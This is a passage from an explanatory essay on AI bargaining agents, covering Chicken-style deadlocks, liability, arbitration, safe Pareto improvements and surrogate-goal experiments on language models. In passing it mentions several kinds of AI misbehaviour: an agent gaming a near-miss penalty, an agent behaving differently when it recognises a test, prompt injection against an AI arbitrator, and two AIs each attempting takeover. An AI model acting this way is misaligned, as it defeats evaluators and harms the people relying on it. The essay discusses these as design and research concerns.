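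Liability is harder to apply when two agents cause a lapse together. If the retailer and the supplier each pay half of the outsiders' losses, the bold agent averages 57.5 and is ahead again. To prevent this, each firm would have to pay the full amount, and the state would keep the excess as a fine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists liability for harms that no single AI system caused as a problem that still needs work.

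A firm also cannot pay more than it has. If the retailer could cover only $100,000 of the outsiders' losses, the bold agent would average 67.5. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer has a reason to test the agent before covering it. But if disasters are rare, the insurer may have little evidence for estimating the risk.

Near misses give earlier warning than lapses, which may be too rare to show up in a short test. A developer can record every negotiation that is still deadlocked in the last minute. If one in ten of those deadlocks ends in a lapse, the developer can penalize each deadlock a tenth as much as a lapse, instead of penalizing the lapses themselves. The agent might then learn to avoid the penalty by holding out until two minutes before the deadline and then settling, so the developer has to keep checking that the recorded near misses still predict lapses.

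Evaluators should look at an agent's worst results as well as its average result. The bold agent's worst 5% of contracts lose the retailer $450,000 each, which matters a great deal if one such loss would bankrupt the retailer. But ranking agents only by their worst results would favour one that gives in to everything. It seems better to rule out agents whose worst results the retailer could not survive, then rank the rest by their average result.

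A bold agent's average score also takes more rounds to measure precisely. In the Chicken matches that Mammadli and colleagues ran, the margin of error was 3.0 points for the Granite model that nearly always dared and 0.3 for the two that never did. Measuring the daring model as precisely would take about a hundred times as many rounds. A leaderboard could publish these margins, and buyers could accept any agent that meets a standard, not only the top-ranked one. That would reduce the reward for a lucky gamble, though nobody can stop buyers from choosing the agent in first place.

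### Firm agents that do not start fights

An agent that always yields never causes a disaster, but opponents that notice will demand more, as they did with GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. A firmer agent could accept an even split or anything close to one, never raise the risk first, and refuse larger demands just often enough to make them unprofitable.

Suppose the opponent demands *d* thousand dollars and would lose *L* thousand from a lapse, when it could have had 50 from an even split. The demand gains it nothing if the agent refuses with a probability of at least

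(*d* − 50) / (*d* + *L*)

The table applies this to a demand for the full $100,000, assuming that opponents who make it never back down and that a lapse costs the agent's own firm $450,000.

| Opponent's loss from a lapse | How often the agent must refuse | Share of demands it must deter to beat always conceding |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 9% | 45% |
| $200,000 | 17% | 60% |
| $100,000 | 25% | 69% |

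Leverage still matters, because an opponent with little to lose is harder to discourage, and each failure to discourage it is more likely to end in a lapse. A small supplier with a policy like this relies heavily on the retailer's agent knowing about the policy and believing it.

The agent also has to recognise coercion. While preparing the experiments described below, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in to threats (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). Others, including strong ones for their time, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Such an agent might, for example, withdraw from a market because a rival threatened to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

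An agent that refuses to give in to threats may mistake ordinary bargaining for a threat. A supplier that says it will sell its boxes elsewhere unless the price rises is only describing its best alternative. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks it will be quite difficult for AI systems to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. Baumann also points out that a policy of refusing threats makes threateners worse off, so they may punish an agent for adopting it.

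Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though they will soon have to deal with each other. In one of their experiments, two driving agents had to clear the way for emergency vehicles. When both used the same unspecialised model, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one was trained to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India, the agents failed in 31 of 40. Both agents had the same goal, so this is a simpler problem than Chicken, but self-play could produce the same kind of mismatch.

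A developer could test its agent against opponents that always yield, never yield, bluff, or expect the other side to give way. It should run each scenario with and without a deadline, keeping the stakes the same, because a model may be restrained only while it has time to recover. The developer also needs records from real negotiations, in case the agent recognises the tests and behaves differently.

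### Changing the rules

A mediator could toss a coin for the disputed $100,000, which would give each firm $50,000 on average with no risk of a lapse. But a firm that thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to hold out expects to do better by holding out itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that if each player in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to a random choice between their preferred outcomes. Each player also has a reason to say it expects the other to swerve, even if it doesn't.

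The firms are more likely to accept such a rule when they sign the original contract, before either knows which of them will have the advantage. A platform that hosts negotiations could also set the rules itself. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can choose whether two people play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. It is hard to say which game is better without knowing how they would play Chicken, so the safest changes are those that improve the result however the agents play.

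Several kinds of rule could help with the packaging dispute:

- **Final-offer arbitration.** Each agent submits one price, and an arbitrator must choose the more reasonable of the two. An exaggerated demand makes the other side's price more likely to win, whereas an arbitrator who splits the difference rewards exaggeration. An AI arbitrator might be open to the kind of prompt injection that worked in the MIT competition.
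- **Escrow.** The old contract continues for 30 days while a third party holds the disputed money. This removes the midnight deadline but turns the dispute into a contest of patience, which is hard on a supplier that is short of cash.
- **A cooling-off period.** After a final refusal, both agents must wait a day while people review the dispute. The pause needs to bring in new information or somebody with the authority to compromise, because otherwise the agents face the same game when it ends.
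- **Verified disclosure.** An auditor confirms that the retailer really has a second supplier. In Powell's model, there is no crisis when both sides know who will accept more risk, and an audit at least stops a firm from inventing alternatives. But it can confirm only leverage, and a firm may have more or less resolve than its leverage suggests.

More disclosure is not always safer. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AIs can verify each other's decision rules, both aggressive and cooperative commitments may become more believable. A sensible protocol might let firms prove what their alternatives to a deal are without letting an agent prove that it will never yield.

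Hammond and colleagues suggest research on human oversight and limits on commitment power, among other directions. These measures should make mistaken commitments less dangerous, but they would also weaken some useful ones, such as a believable promise to accept an arbitrator's decision.

### Replacing the disaster with something harmless

The parties could make failed negotiations less destructive instead of trying to prevent them all. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both countries send armies, they fight a devastating war.

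The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to send only the country's leader if they choose to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war, but the parliaments still reward the commissions as if there had been one. The payoffs below list Aliceland first.

| Who claims the desert | With armies | What the commissions get with leaders only | What the countries get with leaders only |
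|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices, but their worst outcome no longer harms the countries. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and this one is safe because that remains true however the commissions would have played. The parliaments therefore don't need to know the odds of each choice to see that they should agree. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

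Each parliament's instruction has to apply only if the other parliament gives the same one, because a country that sends its army against an unarmed neighbour gets 5 and leaves the neighbour with −5. The parliaments must therefore be able to read each other's instructions and trust the commissions to follow them.

The argument also assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same payoff structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which often change their behaviour when the story around the payoffs changes. A model might treat a quarrel between two leaders as less serious than a war, even if it would lose 3 points in either.

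A *surrogate goal* can work with less help from the other side. In Baumann's example, Alice worries that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the blackmailer carries out that threat, she survives.

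This requires the blackmailer to believe that Alice's goals have changed. The new threat should also be about as attractive to make as the old one. If it is much easier to make, Alice will face more threats, and if it is much harder, blackmailers will go back to threatening her life. In practice, neither side may know how attractive each threat is. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this as one of the main obstacles. A blackmailer who wants the biggest possible threat might also make both at once.

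### Chicken with an outside bettor

The countries could avoid war because they had a harmless option that they would not otherwise have used. Ordinary Chicken has no such option, so most earlier versions of the idea cannot improve it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to improve it with money. In their example, each player gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.

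1. The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting on it.
2. Whatever they write, they then choose actions worth 6 in total, the most the game offers.
3. They make payments so that each ends up with what the written choices would have earned.
4. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9. That leaves 24 to give away, and it goes to an outsider who has bought the right to it in advance.

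If each player writes "dare" a sixth of the time, the outsider collects 24 in one game out of 36, so the right is worth about 0.67 per game. When the outsider pays that price, the players' combined average rises from 5.33 to 6, and nobody crashes.

The method assumes that players can pay any amount and that no money is lost in the transfer. A firm could perhaps pay as much as it would lose from a lapsed contract, but no payment between states could match the losses from a nuclear war. The outsider must also have no influence over the players, and the sale price should stay hidden until the game ends so that it doesn't affect their choices.

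Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested 50,000 random games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. Payments between the players made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to choose, because money lets one side claim more of the gain.

### When a softer failure makes agents bolder

Suppose the packaging firms agree that a failed negotiation will lead to an emergency extension, which costs each of them $50,000 instead of $450,000. The results in the mixed equilibrium depend on what the agents think failure costs:

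| What failure costs each firm | What it costs in the agents' scores | How often each agent holds out | Average result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $450,000 | 10% | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | $450,000 | 10% | $49,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |

The extension helps both firms if their agents still treat failure as a disaster. If the agents take into account that failure now does less harm, they hold out so much more often that both firms end up worse off than without the extension.

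Each firm also has a reason to cheat. If the retailer secretly switches to an agent that always holds out, and the supplier's agent still holds out 10% of the time, the retailer averages $85,000. The supplier should expect this and may refuse the extension unless the retailer can show that its agent has not become more aggressive.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to work out exactly what an agent would have to show. One possible requirement is that the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the agreement. A stricter one is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% of the prize from everyone might meet the first requirement but fail the stricter one, if it would have demanded only 50% without a safety net. A retailer that kept the same agent and instructions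 it used before the agreement would have a better chance of convincing its supplier.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies a related method called renegotiation. Each agent makes its usual demand and looks for a less harmful outcome only if the demands conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device otherwise. With renegotiation, they still fail to agree and each tries to take over, but neither uses the device.

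Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to join such an arrangement, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the packaging game, a failed negotiation would then leave neither firm below zero. These assumptions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, and each must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. They must also not expect agents that stay out of the arrangement to bargain harder against those that join. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also found that one published version of the procedure needs reworking because it offers the softer outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

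An agent that rushes to commit first may also rule out any later agreement of this kind. Even a reasonable safety rule could do so. If a developer forbade its AI to change its goals without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what appears to be the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Its ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. They aimed to make models give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as they had given in to the ordinary one.

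Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt was the simplest method, but it worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as the equivalent ordinary threat. A fresh copy of the model that has been given no information about surrogate goals then responds to the rewritten version.

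The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether models would now try to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The study shows that a surrogate goal can change a model's response to threats without changing much else. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now very old, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. The models could only give in to a threat or refuse. No scenario included another agent choosing which threat to make, so the study didn't test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and use it. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that, in its informal experience, current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot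 of background material. For now, designers probably shouldn't expect agents to discover and apply these methods without help.

### What one designer can do alone

A designer that counts its own firm's losses can end up with the more profitable agent, which is an advantage with buyers who look at average profit. The common objection that a designer who restrains its own agent will lose to one who does not is therefore sometimes wrong.

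The objection holds for the bold agent in the first table, which earned its firm $22,500 more per contract by putting outsiders at risk. A retailer would fall behind its rivals if it were the only one to give up such an agent. The objection also holds when opponents can see that an agent is bold and yield to it.

| Remedy | Can one designer adopt it? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the firm's own losses | Yes | Nothing |
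| Testing with deadlines and varied opponents | Yes | Access to other companies' agents |
| Refusing coercive demands without escalating first | Yes | Opponents that learn of the policy in time |
| Surrogate goals | Often | Threateners that believe in the new goal |
| Counting harm to outsiders | Yes, but it may lose business | Liability rules that also bind rivals |
| Escrow, arbitration and cooling-off periods | No | The other side's consent or a platform's rules |
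| Joint safe Pareto improvements | No | Matching instructions that each side can check |

Some safe improvements need only one side to change. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. One is tempted to steal from it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner can credibly rule out theft, the other robot no longer needs to stand guard. The owner must also adjust what its robot values, so that ruling out theft doesn't affect how the robots settle a separate disagreement about which project to work on.

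A designer can make a conditional offer when a remedy needs both sides to adopt it. For example, a retailer can agree to arbitration only if the supplier does too. The retailer gives up nothing if the supplier refuses, although the supplier may infer from the offer that the retailer is worried about a lapse. If both accept, a court can enforce the agreement.

Rival states have no court that can reliably do this, so they have to check on each other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that the other side can verify only afterwards. Such promises could work for two countries that will still be dealing with each other when a breach is discovered. They offer much less protection if a single breach, such as secretly completing a much more powerful AI system, would decide the contest for good.
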